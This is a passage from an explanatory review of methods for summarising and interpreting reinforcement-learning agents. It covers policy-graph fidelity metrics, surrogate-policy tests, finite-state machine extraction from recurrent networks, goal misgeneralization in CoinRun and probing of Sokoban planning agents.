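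The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy in any of the five games, but only nine people took part. Even if eight of the nine had been right with one method and four with the other, the test would not have found a significant difference. The participants used the slider more than the graph, and about half didn't find the graph useful. Several liked comparing still images without waiting for an animation to repeat, but still images shown in order could offer this without clustering.

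### Predicting the next action

None of these comparisons tested whether people could predict what the agent would do in a new situation. To do that from clips, a viewer has to generalise, and Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied two ways of doing so in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. A viewer can assume that the agent will act as it did in similar situations, or infer the agent's goal and predict its actions from that.

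In simulations, viewers made worse predictions when the researchers chose examples for one method of generalising and the viewer used the other. Their experiment with people showed that people's method varies with context, and that choosing examples to suit the method can improve predictions. The best set of examples therefore depends on the viewer, the task and the agent.

A policy graph gives the usual action for each group of states, so the reader has less to infer. But the reader still has to recognise which group a new situation belongs to, and this can be the hard part. When the CAPS researchers asked people about actions, they had already told them the correct node, so people didn't have to work it out. The CAPS study had no clips, and Lage and colleagues' study had no graphs, so their results don't show which kind of summary leads to better predictions.

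## How is a summary's faithfulness to the agent measured?

A policy graph may misrepresent the agent, so even someone who reads it correctly can be wrong about how the agent behaves. Researchers check a graph by comparing it with recorded play, or by using it to choose actions and seeing how good the resulting play is. In the formulas below, s_t and a_t are the agent's state and action at time t, c_t is the node that contains s_t, and N is the number of moves in the record.

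### Agreement on the next action

The simplest measure is fidelity:

F = (1/N) Σ 1[g(c_t) = a_t],

where g(c) is the most common action in node c, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A low score reveals nodes that mix states with different actions. But fidelity ignores where the actions lead, so the two-node graph of the fetching agent scores 100 per cent although it predicts the action three moves ahead slightly worse than a coin toss.

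Fidelity can also be high because the agent takes one action most of the time. If an agent does nothing on 90 per cent of its moves, a graph with a single node labelled "do nothing" has a fidelity of 90 per cent. Fidelity should therefore be compared with a baseline b, the share of moves on which the agent takes its most common action. For a graph with fidelity F, the ratio (F − b)/(1 − b) is the share of the errors made by always predicting that action that the graph removes. When b is 90 per cent, a graph with a fidelity of 95 per cent removes half of these errors, and one with a fidelity of 91 per cent removes a tenth.

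Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example with a traffic light. Suppose the light is yellow half the time, red 45 per cent of the time and green 5 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does. Going up on green earns a reward, and going up on red incurs a penalty. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red, it chooses at random between left, down and right. We can summarise it with two nodes in different ways:

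| Nodes | Fidelity | Reward if the graph chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Green / yellow and red | 70% | All of it |
| Red / yellow and green | 65% | None |

The second graph predicts left on green because yellow is far more common. Its fidelity is only five points lower, but the agent earns all its reward on the steps that make up those five points. Comparison with a baseline shows the problem, since a one-node graph that always predicts left also scores 65 per cent.

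### Giving more weight to choices that matter

Weighted agreement counts some moves more than others:

F_w = Σ w(s_t) 1[g(c_t) = a_t] / Σ w(s_t).

A natural way to weight states is by the gap in value between the best and worst actions, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* traces this idea of state importance to Clouse (1996). On the four-by-three board, one visit to the cell beside the losing corner would count as much as about 200 visits to the start. This weighting can expose the few critical errors that ruined the CartPole rules of Terra and colleagues.

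However, the weight treats every mistake in an important state as serious. On red, going up is much worse than the other three actions, so the measure heavily penalises a graph that goes left when the agent goes right, although both are harmless. Measuring the lost value avoids this:

(1/N) Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_t, g(c_t))].

The loss is zero for the first traffic-light graph, but this only shows that the graph's actions are as good as the agent's, not that they are the same. Both measures also depend on estimates of Q, which usually come from the agent's own network. If the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action, the measure will understate the importance of avoiding it.

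### Values and predictions further ahead

To measure value error, we work out the value V_G of each node from the rewards and probabilities in the graph, then compare it with the value of each state:

(1/N) Σ [V(s_t) − V_G(c_t)]².

This detects when states with different expected future rewards have been merged, but it misses differences in behaviour that earn the same reward, such as taking parcels to either of two equally distant depots. As with the SAMDP, V may also contain the network's errors. Comparing V_G with the rewards the agent later collected avoids those errors, although the rewards from individual games are noisier.

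Prediction over n steps tests the edges as well as the nodes. Starting from c_t, we follow the graph's probabilities for n moves and record the probability it gives to the agent's actual action:

A_n = average of P_G(a_{t+n} | c_t).

This measure can detect when a summary merges states that share an action but lead to different places, as in the stochastic tests of *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*.

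A_n needs its own baseline because, far enough ahead, most graphs predict only the overall frequency of each action. For the agent that does nothing 90 per cent of the time and takes one other action on the remaining moves, A_n then settles at 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. A reader might mistake that figure for good long-range prediction, even though the graph has lost all information about the starting point. A_n also scores each future action separately, so a graph can do well at every horizon and still allow sequences that the agent never produces.

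### The likelihood of new transitions

Another measure is how probable the graph makes moves that played no part in building it:

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P_G(a_t, c_{t+1} | c_t).

L is measured in bits per move, and lower is better. It detects errors in the probabilities that fidelity misses. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, each to a different node. A graph with the correct probabilities scores 1 bit, while one that gives 90 per cent to left scores 1.74. Fidelity doesn't separate the two graphs, because always predicting left is right half the time in both cases. L becomes infinite if the agent makes even one move that the graph gives zero probability, so researchers have to reserve some probability for unseen moves, and the score depends partly on how much they reserve.

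L is a poor way to compare graphs with different nodes, because a coarse graph has an easier task. A one-node graph always predicts the next node correctly, so its only uncertainty is about the action. The results of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues in the cooking game Overcooked show the problem. They measured entropy, which equals L when we calculate it on the same moves that built the graph. They also split it into uncertainty about the action and uncertainty about the next node. These are the results for the agent trained with an imitation human, in the simplest kitchen:

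| Predicates about the partner | Total entropy (bits) | Entropy of the action (bits) | Reward kept when the graph plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 1.46 | 76% |
| What it is holding | 2.15 | 1.41 | 86% |
| Where it is | 2.10 | 1.38 | 90% |
| Both | 2.21 | 1.31 | 97% |

Total entropy ranks the graph that plays worst as the best. The entropy of the action ranks the graphs correctly here, but it fails in the traffic-light example, where it is 1.15 bits for the good graph and 0.95 for the bad one. The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71 respectively. The bad graph's entropy is lower, and therefore better, because the graph isolates the red light, where the agent acts at random, and its mistake on green affects few moves.

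Scoring only the actions, with P_G(a_t | c_t), lets us compare different groupings because the agent's actions are the same in each. *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020) uses a related likelihood to build the groups. It looks for the abstraction under which a policy acting on abstract states would be most likely to produce the trajectories of an already trained policy. The trained policy then generally takes similar actions in states of the same group, but this objective doesn't require those states to have the same transitions.

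### Letting the graph play

If a simulator is available, the graph can act as a surrogate policy, as it did in Overcooked. The measure is the difference in expected total reward:

ΔR = E[total reward of the agent] − E[total reward of the surrogate].

ΔR captures small errors that lead to larger ones, which agreement on recorded moves can miss. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) found a fault this way. They described Cartpole with ten predicates, and the surrogate often dropped the pole or ran off the track. They suspected that the agent had learned to keep the pole tilted but stable, which none of the predicates could express. After they added two predicates for this situation, the surrogate worked. They conclude that having people check the explanations may not be enough.

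With the new predicates, the surrogates had almost the same average success rate as the original agents, about 78 per cent, across 105 agents trained for between 10,000 and 70,000 steps. For agents trained for up to 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and the originals less than 80 per cent. The surrogates must therefore have done worse than the originals for agents trained longer.

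Climent and colleagues also tested a mixed policy that took each move from either the agent or its graph, chosen at random. This mixture succeeded in 72.95 per cent of games, compared with 5.54 per cent when random actions replaced the graph's. The graph's actions are far more compatible with the agent's than random actions are. But the mixture did worse than either policy alone, which suggests that the two policies sometimes work against each other.

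In a team, a poor surrogate can still score well because of its partner's work. In the Overcooked kitchen where one agent contributed nothing, the pair still earned about 87 per cent of its original reward when a surrogate replaced that agent. Pairing the same partner with a random agent would show how much of the reward depends on the agent being summarised.

### ASAP and one action per cluster

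Bekkemoen and Langseth used a surrogate test to evaluate ASAP (attention-based state space abstraction for policy summarization), the method that labels each node with the features that matter there. One network gives the probability that a state belongs to each cluster, and a further layer turns these probabilities into the feature weights, so states assigned to the same cluster with high probability get nearly the same weights.

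To test the clusters, Bekkemoen and Langseth gave each one the action with the highest average probability among its states, then used these actions to play 100 episodes. They compared ASAP with k-means clusters of other information. The table shows average returns, where higher is better:

| Environment | Clusters | Original agent | ASAP | Clusters of activations | Clusters of raw states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
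| Mountain Car | 5 | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 5 | 500 | 500 | 201 | 44 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73 | −96 | −89 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 306 | 338 | 310 | 51 |

ASAP's surrogate matched the agent's return in Cart Pole and earned 95 per cent of the agent's return in Flappy Bird, where the player has to flap at the right moments to pass between pipes. The six other clusterings all scored 2.10 in every episode of Flappy Bird. The agent rarely flaps, so "do nothing" was probably the most common action in all their clusters. A surrogate that never flaps would agree with the agent on most recorded moves but crash almost immediately.

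As in Cartpole, a surrogate can earn returns similar to the agent's while behaving differently. In Mountain Car, the surrogate built from clusters of activations matched the agent's average return almost exactly, but the standard deviation of its returns was 1.35, compared with 19.17 for the agent. In Swimmer, the ASAP surrogate outscored the agent, so it must have moved differently.

The comparison may also favour ASAP, because Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of clusters by running their method several times and inspecting the results. In *Supplementary Materials for “ASAP”*, they say they wanted the fewest clusters that still captured the agent's behaviour. The variation they report is between episodes, so it doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same clusters.

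The ASAP paper tests the feature weights separately by letting the original policy play with the less important features moved towards their starting values. In Flappy Bird, the policy scored 492 with ASAP's weights, about the same as with full information, and 13 or less with weights from three other methods. ASAP's training directly optimises for this, as the paper acknowledges. In one Mountain Car cluster, the weights for position and velocity are both close to zero because the policy acts there as it would at the start of the game. It may still use both features elsewhere.

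### Training an agent that is easier to summarise

*ATA* (2025) introduces Abstract-Train-Abstract, a method that changes the agent as well as the graph. The method is based on the finding that abstract policy graphs with larger clusters have higher fidelity.

Merging nodes can never raise fidelity on the moves that built the graph. When we split a CAPS node with 40 recorded moves in two, for example, the number predicted correctly rises from 28 to 36. Graphs with larger clusters can still have higher fidelity when we compare different agents or clustering methods, because if an agent acts the same way across a wide range of states, its states are easy to group and its moves are easy to predict. Larger clusters may also help predict new moves, since a node with more data gives better estimates.

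Abstract-Train-Abstract aims to produce such an agent. It trains the agent on abstract states, then clusters these into larger groups in which every state has the same action. The agent receives only the abstract state, so it acts the same way in every ground state that maps to it.

The paper reports fidelity up to 26.63 per cent higher than the state of the art, with competitive rewards. In a user study, the accuracy of people's predictions rose by 35.7 per cent on average. Both gains could come partly from the agent being more predictable to begin with. Applying the same clustering to an ordinarily trained agent would show how much the clustering contributes by itself.

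Abstract-Train-Abstract trains a new agent instead of explaining the one a user already has. Abel proves that learning within an abstraction is not the same as learning in the original environment and grouping the states afterwards. In one of his experiments, the learning algorithm R-Max did not come close to a good policy when it learned from approximately merged states. Abstract-Train-Abstract evidently avoids this failure, since its rewards are competitive, but competitive rewards don't show that the new agent behaves like the old one.

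Comparing the old and new agents' actions directly would help. Suppose the new agent matches the old one in 80 per cent of a set of states, and the graph matches the new agent in 95 per cent of the same states. The graph's fidelity to the old agent is then between 75 and 85 per cent. Someone who hasn't yet deployed an agent can avoid this problem by deploying the new one, which the graph describes.

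### States outside the record

Fidelity, value error and likelihood are averages over recorded states, weighted by how often the agent visited them, so states it never visited don't affect the scores. Two agents that act identically on their usual route and differently everywhere else would produce the same graph with the same scores. Testing on new episodes with the same starting conditions doesn't solve this, because the agent will mostly take the same route again.

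A surrogate reaches some new states because its errors take it off the agent's route. If it has a 1 per cent chance of error on each move, independent of the other moves, it has a 37 per cent chance of making 100 moves without an error. In Cartpole, a noticeable share of the surrogates' failures came early, between about steps 25 and 50. Climent and colleagues attribute these early failures to the simplified description of extreme situations, such as a pole far from upright.

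To check what the original agent would have done in the states the surrogate reaches, we can give the agent each of those states and calculate fidelity on the actions it chooses. The surrogate's score doesn't measure this. We can also start the original agent in unusual positions. If we only have recorded play, we can't support claims about situations unlike those in the record.

### A minimal protocol

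A basic test of a policy graph needs four things:

1. **Held-out episodes.** Set aside whole episodes before clustering the states or choosing the number of nodes. Setting aside single moves is not enough, because the moves just before and after them are often almost identical. The margin of error should come from differences between episodes for the same reason.
2. **A majority-action baseline.** Report fidelity next to the score of a one-node graph, and give the share of correct predictions for each action. A graph that always predicts "do nothing" will then show 0 per cent for flapping.
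3. **Several horizons.** Report predictions for 1, 5 and 20 moves ahead, for example, each with a baseline that uses only the overall frequency of the actions.
4. **Repeated clustering.** Build the graph again with different random seeds and different samples of the training episodes. Report how much the scores vary, and how many of the pairs of states that share a node in one run also share a node in another.

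Comparing the groupings from different runs can reveal a problem that fidelity scores don't detect. One run might group four states as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. If the agent takes the same action in all four states, both graphs have perfect fidelity, even though no two states are grouped together in both.

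## What is lost when different internal situations share one node?

A graph can pass all these tests and still group together states in which the agent's network holds different memories or responds to different features of the scene. More recorded play can reveal these differences only if they affect what the agent does next.

When two internal states share a node, the graph hides any difference between them. If the agent later behaves differently depending on which state it was in, a longer record or a longer prediction horizon can expose the error. If the agent behaves identically from both states throughout the record, but for different reasons, more play of the same sort can't expose the difference, because identical records give identical graphs.

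Two versions of the fetching agent can make the same moves for different reasons. One goes right when its hands are empty and left when they hold the item. The other ignores its observations and counts its moves, going three right and then three left. Both repeat R R R L L L indefinitely, so any graph of one is also a graph of the other. But if someone takes the item away on the return journey, the first agent turns round and the second keeps going left. If the record included games like this, the agents' different reasons would show up as different later moves.

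### Agents that remember

We can detect when a node merges states with different futures by checking whether earlier nodes improve the predictions. When we group the fetching agent's states by position, the agent goes right from position 2 half the time. But it always goes right if it came from position 1, and always left if it came from position 3. Using the previous node as well as the current one raises fidelity from 4/6 to 6/6. When we group the states by what the agent carries, we need the two previous nodes to predict when it will pick up the item. History can't improve predictions in an exact grouping, so any reliable improvement on held-out games shows that a node merges states with different futures.

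This check becomes impractical when an agent remembers events from long ago. For *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells. The agent must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, but it can see only the nearest 9 by 11 cells. Trained agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had already found. The same view of empty ground could therefore lead an agent to search early in the game and to return directly to known food later.

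The researchers tried to predict which patch an agent would return to from seven facts about its experience with each patch. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently, where they had eaten less often and met fewer predators. In a graph built only from the agent's current view, these choices would look random. Checking earlier nodes would not help much, because 20 nodes allow 8,000 possible sequences of the last three, and the relevant visit may have been hundreds of moves ago. Whoever builds the graph has to guess which parts of the history matter, as the researchers did when they chose the seven facts.

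Their agents needed memory, because they performed much worse when the researchers replaced the recurrent part of the network with one that had no memory. The researchers could also use an agent's current memory to estimate its position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future with better than chance accuracy. But they had trained the network to predict the agent's position as an additional task, and without that task the estimates were no better than chance. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent learns to encode its position from foraging alone.

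### Turning memory into a finite-state machine

Instead of guessing which past events matter, we can build the nodes from the agent's memory. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to do this for recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers at each step and use it as memory:

1. Run the trained agent. Record its memory and the features its network extracts from each screen.
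2. Train one autoencoder on the memories and another on the screen features. Each learns to compress its input into a short code, in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstruct the original.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the network, so that all memory and visual information passes through the codes. If the agent now plays worse, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
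4. Run the new network. Treat each distinct memory code as a state with one action, and each distinct screen code as an observation. Record which state follows each combination of state and observation.
5. Merge states and observations where this doesn't change the machine's recorded behaviour.

The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action and the next observation determines the next state. Its edges are labeled with observations instead of probabilities, so it can represent both what the agent remembers and what the agent responds to.

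Koul and colleagues first tested the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. One task required only the current observation, one required only counting, and one required both. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 tests. They then applied it to six Atari games, with four combinations of code lengths for each:

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before merging | States after merging |
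|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In the small Pong machine, a given observation always leads to the same state, regardless of the previous state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong agent doesn't need memory. They also concluded that the Bowling and Freeway agents ignore the screen and follow a fixed sequence of actions, because the machines for those games have only one observation. It would be hard to learn either fact by watching the agents play.

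### What the smallest machine hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found these small machines hard to interpret. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, one state covered both screens with a ghost very close to the player and screens with no threatening ghost. They therefore trained new agents and studied the large machines from step 4 instead. To simplify the drawings, they replaced each long chain of states with one arrow. This left mainly the "decision points", the states where what happens next depends on the observation.

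The table shows one machine for each of five tasks. "Pruning" is a separate test that the researchers ran on the large machines.

| Task | States (decision points) | After merging | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 (2) | 4 (4) | 271 (0) |
| Bowling | 630 (5) | 4 (3) | 546 (0) |
| Boxing | 1,097 (0) | 14 (14) | 1,097 (0) |
| Seaquest | 2,244 (18) | 17 (17) | 1,834 (0) |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 (249) | 19 (19) | 1,321 (230) |

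The Boxing machine had no decision points before merging and 14 afterwards, although both versions reproduce the same play. The fetching agent that counts its moves shows how this can happen. It has six memory states and sees six screens, so a full table of next states has 36 entries. The recorded play fills only six of them, because each memory state always occurs with the same screen. Both teams used a merging method designed for incomplete tables, which allows any merge that doesn't contradict a filled entry. It can therefore merge the three "right" states into one and the three "left" states into another. In the resulting machine, a screen with empty hands leads to "right" and a screen with the item leads to "left", which describes the agent that looks at its hands rather than the one that counts.

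The large machine can't show whether the agent responds to the screen either. It has no decision points in Boxing because no memory state was followed by different states after different observations. But the seven Atari games in this study were deterministic, so an agent that repeats its actions sees the same screens in the same order, and the recorded games can't show whether it would have reacted to a different screen. They fit both the large machine, which suggests that the agent ignores the screen, and the other machine, which suggests that it responds to it.

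Gaps in the table can also affect the score. Merging reduced the Lunar Lander machine's average score from 204.9 to 147. The task is stochastic, so new games probably reached combinations missing from the table, where the merged machine's response was arbitrary.

Danesh and colleagues tested whether the decision points mattered by removing their branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it took the most common one instead. They kept each removal if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance. In Pong, one decision point led to three different loops of actions, and the agent passed through it once for each point played. Which loop it took depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The machine still won 21–0 with only one loop.

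In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The researchers concluded that these agents didn't use observations strategically. This is strong evidence that the decision points weren't needed in the games tested, but the original Pong agent still takes different loops in odd and even rounds. Pruning therefore merges states with different futures whenever the difference doesn't affect the score. A fixed sequence of actions can be enough only because the games are deterministic. In Lunar Lander, 230 of the 249 decision points remained after pruning. In stochastic versions of the Atari games, the machines consisted mostly of states that didn't recur from one game to the next.

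Newer extraction methods have the same limit. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds machines whose decisions match a recurrent network's as closely as possible on sampled trajectories. The two fetching agents would share those trajectories. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) groups memory states with similar geometry and proves that the resulting machines are correct, but the proofs apply to the original networks only under further conditions.

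### Running to the coin or running to the right

Differences in an agent's reasons for acting matter most when it leaves its familiar environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

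In levels where the coin is always at the end, an agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the right can behave identically. They would then have the same policy graph and the same scores. Adding a predicate for "next to the coin" would not separate them, because it is true only at the end of the level. The attributed intentions of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues would not separate them either, because "collect the coin" and "reach the end" would have the same probability in every node.

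When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Similarly, we can't tell from recorded actions which of two rewards an agent pursues if the actions are optimal for both.

Counting coins is a weak test of the agent's goal, because an agent that just runs to the right will pick up some by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

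Moving the coin rules out one explanation, but the agent might still be heading for the wall instead of simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates the value of each state, gave its highest values just before the wall. It gave almost the same value to a scene whether or not the coin was visible.

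This mismatch between the critic and the agent's actions is a problem for any graph that uses value estimates to form nodes, as APG Gen and the SAMDP do. A reader of such a graph could conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, even though the agent will run past it.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level also learned to find them elsewhere. Someone summarising a finished agent can likewise record games with the coin in different places, and the graph would then show the agent running past it. But this works only for explanations that someone has thought to test, and nobody would have learned about the wall by moving the coin.

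### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Researchers can also look for an agent's reasons inside its network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game, but its network repeats its computation three times before each move.

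The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Probes given the 32 activations for a square did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the activations often formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved.

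These routes developed over time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, the network repeated its computation 15 times and the probes' predictions improved. In some examples, the agent seemed to choose a short route, find that it was blocked, and switch to a longer one. The board doesn't change during these steps, so a graph whose nodes describe the board would put them all in one node, with a "stand still" arrow leading back to it. The graph would not show any route that the agent considered and then abandoned.

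Predicting a plan from activations doesn't show that the agent follows it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Each probe has a list of weights for every answer it can give. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size:

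| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also sometimes sent the agent along the long route, so the comparison with them matters. The probe weights did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information they represent. A graph of the agent's ordinary play could not establish this.

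But we learn little from these experiments about the agent's behaviour as a whole. The researchers chose in advance which facts to look for, and would have missed a plan that the network represented in another form. Their examples show that the agent can abandon a route, but not how often it does so in ordinary games. The 200 levels for each type of route came from rotating and reflecting only 25 designs. A policy graph with nodes for standing still, pushing a box and being stuck would show how often each occurs and what usually follows. It could also show where to look inside the network. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type often pause before acting, and that their plans change faster during these pauses. In a graph, the pauses would appear as unexplained loops that someone could investigate with probes.

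### Does clustering activations solve the problem?

The nodes of a policy graph don't have to come from the board or the screen. If we cluster activations instead, as Zahavy and colleagues did, two moments that look the same on the screen but lead to different behavior can go into different nodes. This would help with the foraging agent if its memory differs between exploring and returning, and with the Sokoban agent if its activations change enough while it stands still.

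It works less well for different reasons, because clustering depends on the distance between activations and not on how the network uses them. Suppose a network has two activations, u and v, and goes right whenever v is above zero:

| State | u | v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | right |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | right |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | left |

With two clusters, k-means groups A with C, which are only 0.2 apart but lead to opposite actions, and puts B on its own. The distances are the same whether or not the network uses u. If nothing in the network uses u, the division between A and B is meaningless, but if the network stores u in memory, u may affect a later action.

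Something similar happened in Breakout when Koul and colleagues compressed the network's activations. After clearing the first board, the agent has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders reconstructed this rare situation poorly, so the new network never pressed the button and the game timed out, which explains why its score fell from 773 to 423 or less. A small average reconstruction error did not guarantee that the compressed codes kept the information the agent needed.

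Clusters can also be ambiguous in the same way as CoinRun. In Ninja, one of the games in which Zhang and colleagues clustered a network's features, the agent scores by touching a mushroom at the far right of the level. Their cluster of moments when the character touches the mushroom therefore also contains the moments when it reaches the end. People who watch the clips can agree that "touching the mushroom" describes them well, but their agreement doesn't show whether the agent was looking for the mushroom or just running right.

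Even when a probe can read a fact from the activations, the agent may make little use of what the probe has found. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested probes on another Sokoban network by using them to change the activations and try to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time with a probe for box movements, but only 20.7 per cent of the time with a probe for the agent's own movements. Bush and colleagues had much more success changing the agent's route, but they used a different network and specially designed levels, and repeated the change throughout the game.

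Taufeeque and colleagues then examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one activation for every square, and identified 59 that represent future paths. Preventing these 59 from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The account is incomplete because they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

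Researchers could test the nodes of an activation graph in a similar way. Suppose clustering the foraging agent's memory produced one node for exploring and another for returning to food. They could copy the memory from a moment when the agent was returning into an agent that is exploring at the same place in the same arena, with the same view. As a control, they would copy in a memory from another moment of exploration, since any sudden change might disturb the agent. If the agent headed for a known food patch much more often with the "returning" memory than with the control, something that differs between the two nodes must affect its behaviour. They would still have to change smaller parts of the memory to find out whether the important difference is the location of the food, the agent's hunger or something else missing from the cluster's label.
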